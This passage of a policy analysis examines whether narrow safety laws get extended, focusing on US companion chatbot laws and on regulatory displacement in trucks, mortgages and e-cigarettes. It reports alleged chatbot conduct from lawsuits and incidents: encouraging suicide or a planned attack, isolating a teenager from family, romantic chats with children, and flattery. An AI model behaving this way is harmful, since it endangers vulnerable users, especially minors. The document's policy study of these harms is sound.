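|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboat inspection, 1852 | Ferries, tugs, towing boats and canal boats | 12 | No known disaster | Inspection and licensing from 1864 |
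| US steamboat inspection, 1852 | Freight steamers | 14 | Probably the *Sultana*, a covered vessel | Inspection from 1866 |
| US inspection of all steam vessels, 1871 | Diesel towing vessels | More than 60 | Bridge collapses in 2001 and 2002 | Law in 2004, rule in 2016 |
| US food and drug law, 1906 | Medical devices and cosmetics | 32 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug | Bans on adulteration and misbranding |
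| US safety review of new drugs, 1938 | Medical devices | 38 | Dalkon Shield | Review by risk class, with wide exceptions |
| US device law, 1976 | Laboratory-developed tests | 48 | Growth of complex tests | Court vacated the 2024 rule in 2025 |
| US review of new chemicals, 1976 | Existing chemicals | 40 | Weak powers and conflicting state rules | Compulsory evaluations, a few at a time |
| European notification of new chemicals, 1979 | Existing chemicals | 27 | Slow official assessments | Registration between 2010 and 2018 |

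The median delay for the seven extensions that succeeded is 32 years. That figure is not a sound basis for predicting when an AI law will be extended, because these cases are well known largely as a result of a disaster or a long political fight. Adding light trucks or e-cigarettes to the table would not make it a representative sample.

The selection of cases could mislead in either direction. Few historians study quick, uncontroversial extensions, and the 1864 one is easy to miss even in the statute book, so typical delays may be shorter than those in the table. But the selection also misses classes that legislators never added, because there is no amending Act to find. There is no count of such classes for any of the three fields, so the table can show how long successful extensions took but not how often a narrow first law is later extended.

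The starting dates are also debatable. Laboratory-developed tests were mostly simple in 1976, so it is unfair to call all 48 years a failure to regulate a known danger. The count for towing vessels could reasonably start with the Safety Board's warning in 1968, which would reduce the delay to 36 years, still far longer than any class of AI system has existed in its present form.

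## What happened after the first companion chatbot laws

New York enacted a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and California followed that October. By the end of October 2026, both states had passed a second one. Among AI rules, these laws are the most direct test of whether narrow rules are later extended to other systems. California mainly added duties for companies it already regulated, while New York also extended its rules to general chatbots that its 2025 law had probably missed.

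### The deaths behind the laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after confiding for months in a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Chinese policy experts often cited his mother's lawsuit. Google and Character.AI told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle it, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*.

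Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. They allege that the chatbot "positioned itself" as his only confidant and displaced his family, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*.

Setzer used Character.AI, which openly offers companionship, while Raine used ChatGPT, which people use for homework, code and much else. A law limited to apps sold as companions would have covered Character.AI but might have missed ChatGPT. California's first companion law, SB 243, was already before the legislature when Raine died. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill gained attention after his death and after news of internal Meta documents that described "romantic" chats with children.

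Both 2025 laws were fairly light. New York required companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they were talking to a machine (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). California required a similar protocol. For users it knew to be minors, a company also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material (ZwillGen, *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation*, 2025).

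### California keeps the class and adds duties

California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, grew out of a veto. In 2025 the legislature had also passed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it but promised to build on SB 243 the following year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) recounts that Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The two sponsors dropped the measure after other child safety groups criticised both its content and the way it had been proposed. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0. Newsom signed the final version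 on 10 September 2026.

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, report that the law keeps SB 243's exclusions and adds two, for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use and for employers that provide one to their own staff. Judging by the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new exclusions apply only to the new duties, so a college whose chatbot meets the definition would still need the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires.

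The duties are far heavier than before. From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and document what it did to reduce those risks. By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications, and a child may use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The penalty for an intentional violation is up to $15,000 per affected child.

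A company that can't determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, but one that keeps children out has to do little more than check ages and explain publicly how it does so.

SB 1119 is therefore a clear case of deepening, though it covers a very slightly smaller class than before. Legislators also narrowed one of its main duties. The July version required every operator to have an independent audit every year, and a group representing start-ups objected to the cost. The final version requires an audit every two years, generally starting by 2029, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

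The change also seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. In between, the state's companion chatbot rules will apparently not require break reminders for children or measures against sexually explicit material. Companies may well keep these protections anyway, since they will need them again by July.

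### New York widens the class

New York started with a narrower definition, so it had more room to extend it. Its 2025 law covers only chatbots that combine memory and personal dialogue with unprompted questions about emotions. It also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" improving efficiency or giving research or technical help. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points out that this wording leaves it unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. California's matching exclusion applies to systems "used only for" such purposes, so it plainly doesn't exempt ChatGPT.

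The new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, removes most of that doubt. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) introduces the term "covered AI companion". The term covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if it doesn't behave like a companion. The class includes the companions defined in 2025 but "is not limited to" them.

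The drafters rewrote the exclusions too. They used the 2025 definition of an AI companion without its third paragraph, where the old exclusions begin in the copy published by Counsel Stack. The new exclusions cover a customer service, efficiency or research tool only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and the tool is *unable* to respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally or for employee productivity are exempt without that condition.

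New York's 2025 law probably didn't cover the office assistant that some customers talk to about their marriages, because the assistant didn't ask about feelings unprompted. The new law covers it if the company sells it to the public, since it will discuss almost anything, but an employer can still use it internally.

Two of the behaviours that defined the class in 2025 are now banned in chatbots' conversations with minors. The new law lists twelve "unsafe" features, including unprompted emotional questions and the use of personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. Others include flattery, claims to experience human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. A company could have left the 2025 class by removing the emotional questions, but the new law requires it to remove them for minors.

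Companies must either check that a user is an adult or switch these features off. From 1 January 2027, the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also add features to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, but cannot extend the law to new kinds of system.

| State | Class under the 2026 law | Main new duties | Kind of change |
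|---|---|---|---|
| California | Same definition as in 2025, with two more exclusions | Age checks, risk assessments, limits on children's use and audits | Deepening |
| New York | Most generative chatbots, with exclusions for restricted tools and internal business use | Ban on twelve features for minors | Extension and deepening |

The wider scope was deliberate. Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, described it in the fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) as regulating "advanced chatbots" and said that its sponsors had written it with the attorney general. Business groups objected to that scope. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants, which it said didn't pose the harms the bill was meant to address. The final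 exclusions address only part of that complaint. A tutoring app that can discuss only fractions may still be covered, because tutoring isn't obviously customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance.

A law's breadth matters more when the duties it imposes are heavy. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes that several of the banned features are broadly worded or undefined, and asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot tutor that tells a nine-year-old her essay is wonderful may be encouraging her or flattering her, a distinction that would not matter under a disclosure rule.

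Opponents also used the existing laws as an argument. Sepe (2026), in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the bill conflicted with New York's own 2025 law, and the trade group TechNet complained of overlap between California's two laws. Neither argument stopped the new bill. New York's bill includes a sentence stating that the new article does not replace the old one, so some companies will have to follow both.

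### Ten more states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September, before the second laws in California and New York. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

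The main duties of the 2025 laws have spread almost unchanged. All twelve states require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Ten of them, all except New York and Rhode Island at that point, added duties towards minors. Connecticut goes furthest in one respect, by forbidding companies to offer a companion bot to a minor if they can reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Newsom vetoed a similar rule in California.

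As companion chatbot laws have spread to more states, they have come to cover a wider class of systems. Most of the laws cover bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Colorado's law could therefore apply to a chatbot that keeps no memory of users between conversations, while California's might not.

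These states copied rules written for companion chatbots and applied them to conversational AI in general. This is a weaker kind of extension than New York's, because Colorado's law gives no new protection to someone in California unless companies find it easier to build one product for the whole country. The practical difference may also be modest, since California's definition already covers many general assistants.

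In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found bills in six states that closely resembled one Oregon had just passed. Five of them exempted chatbots housed within another service. This could spare Google and Meta, which put chatbots into products people already use. The exemption would also create the opposite of the British gap over Grok, because it would cover the standalone chatbot but not the one inside another service.

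Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions. A spokesman for Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Six months later, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Hawaii's March bill contained the exemption, but Tobey and colleagues describe the resulting law as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

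States have also passed laws that deal only with chatbots offering, or claiming to offer, mental health care. Tobey and colleagues found at least eight, the earliest of them in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. These laws now overlap with the companion chatbot laws, several of which also ban chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado's companion law extends that ban to posing as dietitians and lawyers.

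### What the laws leave out, and why

The most common exemption is for business tools, especially customer service bots, usually because a bot that answers questions about a parcel doesn't form a relationship with anyone. California excludes game characters and voice assistants for similar reasons. ZwillGen observes that these exclusions depend on what the product can't do, and New York's new law takes the same approach to customer service. Such exemptions are fairly safe because a product loses its exemption when it gains the ability that worried legislators.

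A second reason is that wide rules could deprive children of useful products. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, recommends targeted safeguards against documented harms. It argues that many bills just copy age checks and bans from social media policy, where they were ineffective. This is a better argument against particular duties than against covering a wide class of AI systems, because a homework tool can refer a suicidal child to a crisis line and remain just as useful for homework.

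Audits for smaller companies are delayed because of cost, not hazard, and a small company can still run a dangerous chatbot.

The exemption for chatbots inside other services is the hardest to justify. A lonely teenager can have the same conversation with an assistant whether it has its own app or is built into a messaging service, and the built-in one is, if anything, easier to find.

### Harm in covered and excluded products

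Fraser and colleagues list the incidents that made companion chatbots a political issue. Some involved specialised apps: Character.AI in the Setzer case, Chai in the death of a Belgian father, and Replika in the case of a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Others involved general assistants, including Raine's death and a case in which a man who had been talking to a chatbot killed his mother and then himself. Fraser and colleagues conclude that many of the most dramatic cases involved general-purpose chatbots and recommend that new laws cover these products, as New York's 2026 law does.

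Later lawsuits support the same conclusion. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini assistant had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reports. Those laws apply whether or not a product counts as a companion, so the states didn't have to argue about whether ChatGPT was one.

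None of this shows that general assistants are more dangerous per user. ChatGPT has around 800 million users. If a companion app had 20 million users and they came to serious harm ten times as often, ChatGPT would still account for four times as many cases. A legislator deciding whom to cover may care most about the total, but one deciding how strict the duties should be also needs the rate per user, which nobody has measured.

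Fraser and colleagues treat the incidents as warnings about plausible ways chatbots could do serious harm, such as reinforcing a delusion or failing to involve another person, and not as proof that chatbots generally cause suicide or violence. They also point out that coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been using AI.

The remaining exclusions are hard to judge. None of the listed incidents involves a customer service bot, game character or smart speaker. This is some evidence that the usual exclusions are reasonable, because these products are common and grieving families have every reason to look for a cause. But a family is more likely to search a long ChatGPT history than a child's conversations with a game character, so the absence of cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

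*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* also criticises the 2025 New York and California laws for relying too heavily on crisis referrals and reminders. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human, so reminders will help only some of them. The paper's three authors, a lawyer, a psychologist and an information systems scholar, think good regulation needs three kinds of rules: age limits and blocks on harmful content, measures against unhealthy relationships, and ways to hold companies to account.

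The 2026 laws address much of this criticism. Both restrict flattery and simulated attachment, and California adds risk assessments and audits. Neither creates the open-ended duty of care that Fraser and colleagues want, which would require a company to look after its users' interests even where no specific rule applied. Fraser and colleagues would also combine the American focus on companionship with Australia's method of setting scope. Australia's code covers services able to generate or provide access to harmful content, so it can apply to an assistant whether or not it is a companion. It also places duties on platforms that distribute AI models. Their study is openly normative, compares only a few wealthy jurisdictions and doesn't measure harm, so it is more useful for finding gaps in the laws than for predicting which gaps will hurt people.

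### The GUARD Act

Congress has not extended any of these rules nationally. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. It would also apply a lighter rule to all AI chatbots, requiring them to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups called the bill's language too broad.

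The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025), and the full Senate had apparently not voted on it by early December. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) called the future of federal rules unclear because the Senate's versions differed. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

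Federal pressure may lead states to prefer narrow laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Brian McGinnis, a lawyer interviewed by ABA Journal, expected states to keep legislating on companion chatbots but thought they might choose narrow bills about specific harms over broad AI laws.

### What the record shows so far

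New York enacted its extension about seventeen months after the original law. The quickest extension among the steam, medicine and chemical laws took twelve years. Passing a narrow law did not end the political will to pass another in either state, at least while new lawsuits were still being filed.

The extension was small, however. New York moved from companion chatbots to other chatbots, which use the same technology and often come from the same companies. Neither state's new law covered AI that doesn't hold conversations. Two states are also too few to show how often legislatures extend their first laws, and both had unusually active legislatures. It is too early to know whether legislators in the ten states that joined later will return to the subject. What they do will test a prediction by Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, who told Transformer that weak bills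 could leave legislators feeling "like they did their job".

There is little sign that the states learned from running their first laws. New York legislators introduced the new bill on 27 January 2026, less than three months after the 2025 law took effect. Newsom signed SB 1119 ten months before companies had to file their first annual reports under SB 243. Deaths, lawsuits, a veto and an abandoned ballot measure explain the timing much better than experience with the first laws does. Legislators may have learned from those events, but legislators in a state without a chatbot law could have learned the same things.

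The states' original definitions explain more of the difference in how they later changed their laws. California's definition was already wide enough to cover ChatGPT, so after Raine's death legislators could concentrate on the duties the law imposed. New York's may not have been, so its legislators also had to change which products the law covered. Counting only extensions would make New York look more responsive than California, but only because California's law had covered more products from the start.

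### Data that would show whether the exclusions matter

California's first reports are due in July 2027. Companies must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, since it rises both when more users are in distress and when a company gets better at noticing distress. The reports will not cover products outside the class. California's attorney general must also open a complaints channel by January 2028, but only for companion chatbots. The July version of SB 1119 would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law does not.

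Hawaii may offer a better comparison. If its law has no exceptions for business and other narrow uses, its regulators could see complaints about products that the other states exclude. Only a few complaints about game characters or shopping assistants, after several years of heavy use, would suggest that the other states' exceptions do little harm. A complaint rate per user close to that of companion apps would be a strong argument for removing them. Hawaii has a small population, so researchers would need to count minor failures as well as deaths.

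Researchers could ask trained testers, without waiting for complaints, to send the same scripted messages, including some that hint at suicidal thoughts, to companion apps, general assistants, game characters, customer service bots and chatbots inside other services. They would record which products referred the tester to help and which continued the conversation as usual. Repeating the test in states with broad laws and states with narrow ones would show whether legal coverage changes what a product does. The test would not measure how often real users say such things to each product, so coroners and hospitals would also have to start asking which chatbots a person had used.

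## Whether activity moves into the classes a law leaves out

A teenager who dislikes the new limits on a companion chatbot can switch to a different chatbot within a minute. If many users did so, or if companies redesigned their products so the law didn't cover them, the law could make every covered product safer and still leave much of the harm in place. Economists have long studied this problem in banking, and researchers have measured it in other industries.

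### The boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that a rule that constrains banks puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside the rule, so business moves to those firms. The more effective the rule is for the banks it covers, the stronger the incentive to move business outside it.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report on the lessons of the 2008 crisis, argues in an appendix that customers move across the regulatory boundary in search of better returns, and that regulated firms open connected businesses on the other side. Before the crisis, banks had set up legally separate investment vehicles to hold risky assets. When those vehicles got into trouble, some banks felt unable to let them fail, so those banks still carried the risk. In a panic, customers move their money back to regulated firms. The unprotected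 firms then have to sell assets in a hurry, which makes the crisis worse.

Something similar had happened in Britain in 1973 and 1974. Fringe banks, lenders outside the Bank of England's controls, financed much of the property boom and collapsed with it. The Bank organised a rescue for the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks.

The report doesn't treat every such flow as a failure. British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London. Their job was to keep important British banks from overstretching themselves, and they cared less about bad loans made by others. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a child safety law, which is meant to protect the child whichever company made the chatbot.

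According to the report, if regulated firms aren't looking for ways around a rule, it may simply be ineffective. A lack of avoidance can therefore mean either that legislators drew the boundary in the right place or that the rule costs companies too little to be worth avoiding. Goodhart and Lastra (2010) add in *Border Problems* that activity can move to a country with different rules while staying in the same class.

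### A simple model of displacement

A little algebra shows how much movement a rule can tolerate. Set the total harm from a class before the rule at 1. The rule averts a share *e* of the harm from activity that stays in the class. A share *s* of the activity moves outside, where each unit causes *m* times as much harm as it did before the rule. The harm that remains is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) + *sm*

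and the net reduction is

1 − [(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) + *sm*] = *e* − *s*(*e* + *m* − 1).

Suppose a rule averts 40% of the harm in its class (*e* = 0.4) and 30% of the activity moves out. If the activity that moves is as harmful as it was before the rule (*m* = 1), total harm falls by 28% instead of 40%. If it becomes 1.5 times as harmful (*m* = 1.5), total harm falls by only 13%. The break-even point is *e* / (*e* + *m* − 1), so in the second case the rule increases total harm once more than 44% (0.4 / 0.9) of the activity has moved.

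When *m* is exactly 1, a rule can't backfire, but it loses the same share of its benefit as the share of activity that left. Backfiring requires the alternatives to be worse than the original product was before regulation, which can happen when people leave a large company with some safeguards for a small one with none. But *m* can also be close to zero. If a company takes its office assistant out of California's companion class by making it decline personal conversations, it removes the hazard too. This is a form of compliance, but anyone measuring avoidance by counting the products that leave the class would wrongly include it.

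According to Goodhart, *s* depends on *e*. Purely for illustration, the next table sets the share of activity that leaves at three quarters of the share of harm averted.

| Harm averted inside the class | Activity that leaves | Net reduction if *m* = 1 | Net reduction if *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 17% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| 60% | 45% | 33% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 2% |

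On these assumptions, tightening the rule eventually makes the result worse, and this happens much sooner when the alternatives are more dangerous. The straight-line relationship is invented, and a real one might jump sharply, for example once complying costs more than redesigning the product.

The model also treats all users alike, although those at greatest risk may be the quickest to leave. And *s* should include only the movement that the rule caused. People change products for many other reasons, and most of the work in the studies that follow went into separating the effect of the rule from the effects of those other reasons.

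### Light trucks under fuel economy rules

Since 1978 the United States has required each carmaker's new vehicles to meet a minimum average number of miles per gallon. Cars had to average 18 at first and 27.5 by the 1990s. Light trucks, a class that includes pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs), had an easier target, which rose only from 17.5 in 1982 to 20.6, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Unsafe at Any Speed?* According to S&P Global, the usual justification is that vehicles for hauling cargo have to be larger and heavier, but most SUVs now carry passengers.

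*Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) reports that light trucks grew from roughly 20% of passenger vehicle sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. The Chicago Fed attributes the decline in the average fuel economy of new vehicles after the mid-1980s to this shift. During the 1990s, average fuel economy improved within each class, so a regulator who looked at cars and trucks separately would have thought the rules were working. But the combined average fell because so many buyers had moved to trucks, which use more fuel.

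The rules did not cause all of this. Petrol became cheaper in the 1980s, and the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that buyers tend to choose heavier vehicles when fuel prices fall. The economist Paul Godek tried to separate the causes in *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"* (1997) and concluded that the standard had increased demand for light trucks. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his figures, their share grew from under 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 1995, and the rules caused about half of the increase.

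Jianwei Xing of Peking University later presented a much smaller estimate at the American Economic Association session *Consumer Behavior and Passenger Vehicle Fuel Economy Regulation* (2020). Xing modelled how buyers choose vehicles and how carmakers respond, then simulated a market in which cars and trucks faced the same standard. Xing estimated that the separate standards raised sales of light trucks by 4.9% and cost society $2.83 billion in 2014. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Godek estimated the effect of the whole programme up to 1995, while Xing removed only the difference between the classes. By Xing's period, carmakers could also use credits earned in one class to make up a shortfall in the other, which reduces the advantage of classifying a vehicle as a truck.

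It is also hard to give this case a single value of *m*, because the switch from cars to trucks made some harms worse and reduced another. Trucks burn more fuel, and Xing counts the extra danger to other road users as a cost. But Godek found that the standards had made cars lighter and so less safe for the people inside, and that the switch to heavier trucks partly offset this.

Some carmakers designed vehicles to count as light trucks, which faced less strict rules than cars. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, mention a small Chrysler model from 2001 designed this way. Regulators took decades to respond. From the 2011 model year they counted small two-wheel-drive SUVs as cars, which moved nearly 1.1 million vehicles, or 9.4% of that year's sales, into the stricter class, according to the Department of Energy. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE)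 Vehicles Rule III* (2025), NHTSA, the US road safety agency, proposed reclassifying vehicles again from the 2028 model year, and S&P Global expected many more utility vehicles to become cars. The final rule (2026), which the agency's head signed on 25 September, also changes how the agency classifies vehicles.

### Mortgages after the financial crisis

After 2008, American banks faced stricter capital rules and heavy legal costs over their earlier lending. Many banking rules apply only to companies that take deposits, so a mortgage company that raises its money elsewhere can make the same home loan without following them.

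These non-bank lenders nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, wanted to know how much of that growth came from regulation and how much from better technology, since many of the newcomers took applications online. They used the fact that four changes hit some places harder than others:

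- Banks had to hold more capital.
- New capital rules made it less attractive for banks to own the right to collect other lenders' mortgage payments for a fee.
- Banks faced lawsuits over their past lending.
- Some lenders came under a different supervisor when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision.

Banks cut back more where they faced more constraints, and non-banks filled only part of the gap, so some of the lending apparently stopped instead of moving. This suggests that technology was not the only cause, since non-banks should then have grown just as fast where local banks had escaped these pressures.

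Slides by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues on an earlier version of the study show how sensitive such estimates can be. Across 3,117 counties, average exposure to bank lawsuits was associated with a 6.5-percentage-point increase in non-banks' market share, compared with no exposure. But big banks attracted most of the lawsuits and may have been retreating for other reasons. When the researchers accounted for big banks' share in each county, the estimate fell to about 2.3 points.

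To get a national figure, Buchak and colleagues built a model of borrowers and lenders and switched each cause on and off. In the model, regulation accounted for roughly 60% of non-bank growth and technology for 30%. In a 2017 draft, they put the shares at about 55% and 35%, which is reassuringly close, although both versions rest on much the same model.

Evidence from personal lending points the same way. Seru (2019), in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, describes a study by Tang of a change in accounting rules. From 2011, banks had to count certain loans on their balance sheets, and the affected banks tightened their lending. In areas with more of these banks, applications to Lending Club, a website that connects borrowers with investors, rose by 25%. However, *Nonbank Growth and Local Housing Booms* found places where banks and non-banks were both lending more, with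 non-bank lending growing twice as much, so non-banks there weren't just taking over business that banks had dropped.

For activity to move, the alternatives must also be able to do the same job. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that non-banks replaced banks in loans that lenders could easily sell, but not in loans that lenders had to keep and finance themselves.

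The movement probably did little to increase harm to a typical borrower, but it may have left the financial system more exposed. According to the slides, non-bank loans were only 0.02% to 0.04% more likely to default, so *m* for that borrower was probably close to 1. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, reports that non-banks handled payments on 27% of federally backed mortgages in 2014 and 66% in 2024, and warns that they rely on short-term credit that can disappear in a downturn. If a large non-bank failed, the harm would be out of proportion to the number of loans that had moved.

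### Disposable e-cigarettes

In January 2020 the FDA said it would act against e-cigarettes that used prefilled flavoured cartridges, apart from tobacco and menthol flavours. Teenagers preferred cartridge devices, especially those made by Juul. Disposable e-cigarettes could keep their fruit and sweet flavours unless a company aimed them at minors. None of these products had the FDA's authorisation, so the agency was choosing which to pursue first, but companies had much the same reason to switch to disposables as if a law had exempted them.

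The National Youth Tobacco Survey questions a sample of American school pupils each year. It found that the share of high school e-cigarette users who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020.

The share of high school students using any e-cigarette fell from 27.5% to 19.6% over the same year, so the shift to disposables does not by itself show that the rule failed within months. Multiplying overall use by disposables' share of users shows that disposable users rose from about 0.7% of all high school students to 5.2%, while users of other devices fell from about 26.8% to 14.4%. The growth in disposable use was about a third as large as the fall in use of other devices.

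The survey also cannot show that the FDA's policy caused either change. Researchers collected the 2020 answers between mid-January and mid-March, and enforcement began on 6 February, so some students answered before it started. Juul had already withdrawn its fruit flavours and then mint in late 2019. An outbreak of serious lung injuries linked to vaping had frightened many users that year, and in December Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21. The survey has no comparison group of students unaffected by the policy, so it is much weaker evidence of cause than the mortgage study.

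Shop sales continued to shift toward disposables, which rose from about 25% of e-cigarette units sold in January 2020 to 52% in December 2022. Total monthly sales rose from 15.5 million to 22.7 million units over the same period. These figures include sales to adults and exclude online sales and specialist vape shops. Disposables also became the most common type of device among school pupils, but the number of pupils using e-cigarettes fell from 5.4 million in 2019 to about 1.6 million in 2024. The survey changed its methods during the pandemic, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but it is hard to argue that the policy backfired among teenagers.

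One brand, the popular disposable Puff Bar, then moved a second time. It came under pressure from the FDA in 2020 and returned in early 2021 with nicotine that its maker said came from a laboratory. The law defined a tobacco product as one made or derived from tobacco, so synthetic nicotine arguably fell outside it. In March 2022, Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source. The extension took about a year, far less than most of those for steam vessels, medicines and chemicals, perhaps because the product was otherwise identical and nobody could claim that it needed separate study.

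### How much movement the rules caused

| Case | Growth outside the stricter class | Part attributed to the rule | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light trucks | From under 20% of sales in 1980 to about 40% in 1995 | About half (Godek) | Cheaper petrol, changing tastes |
| Non-bank mortgages | Share nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015 | About 60% (Buchak and colleagues) | Online technology |
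| Disposable e-cigarettes | From 2.4% to 26.5% of high school users between 2019 and 2020 | Unclear | Juul's own withdrawals, a higher minimum age, fear of lung injury |

These percentages describe how much of the growth outside a class the rule explains, whereas *s* is the share of the original activity that left. For light trucks, the rules explain half of a 20-point increase in market share, or 10 points. Cars had about 80% of the market at the start, so roughly one car sale in eight moved because of the rules. If, to use round numbers, non-banks went from 25% to 50% of the mortgage market, regulation would explain 15 points of that increase, or a fifth of the banks' original 75.

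Movement on that scale would reduce a rule's benefit by between an eighth and a fifth if the alternatives were no more harmful. It would come close to cancelling the benefit only if they were several times more harmful. Typical values of *s* could well be lower, because these cases are famous for the movement they caused, and economists are less likely to study a rule that nobody avoided.

Each of the three markets had a substitute that did nearly the same job for the customer and was already on sale or easy to produce. Much less lending moved where non-banks could not supply a good substitute, as with loans that lenders have to keep.

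### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers commonly sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over within its permitted conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

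California's permit system for autonomous vehicles starts at Level 3. Companies that test these vehicles on public roads need a permit and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and they must report collisions. The law excludes systems that can't drive without a person's active control or monitoring, so Level 2 cars don't need a permit, regardless of how much of the steering they do.

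In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous under state law because an employee was always watching. The Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit. It had failed to leave the regulated class by relabelling its cars, so it crossed the other kind of boundary that Goodhart and Lastra describe, the one between jurisdictions. Uber obtained a California permit the following March but also kept testing in Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. California's permit rules might not have prevented the death, since the safety driver was reportedly watching a video at the time.

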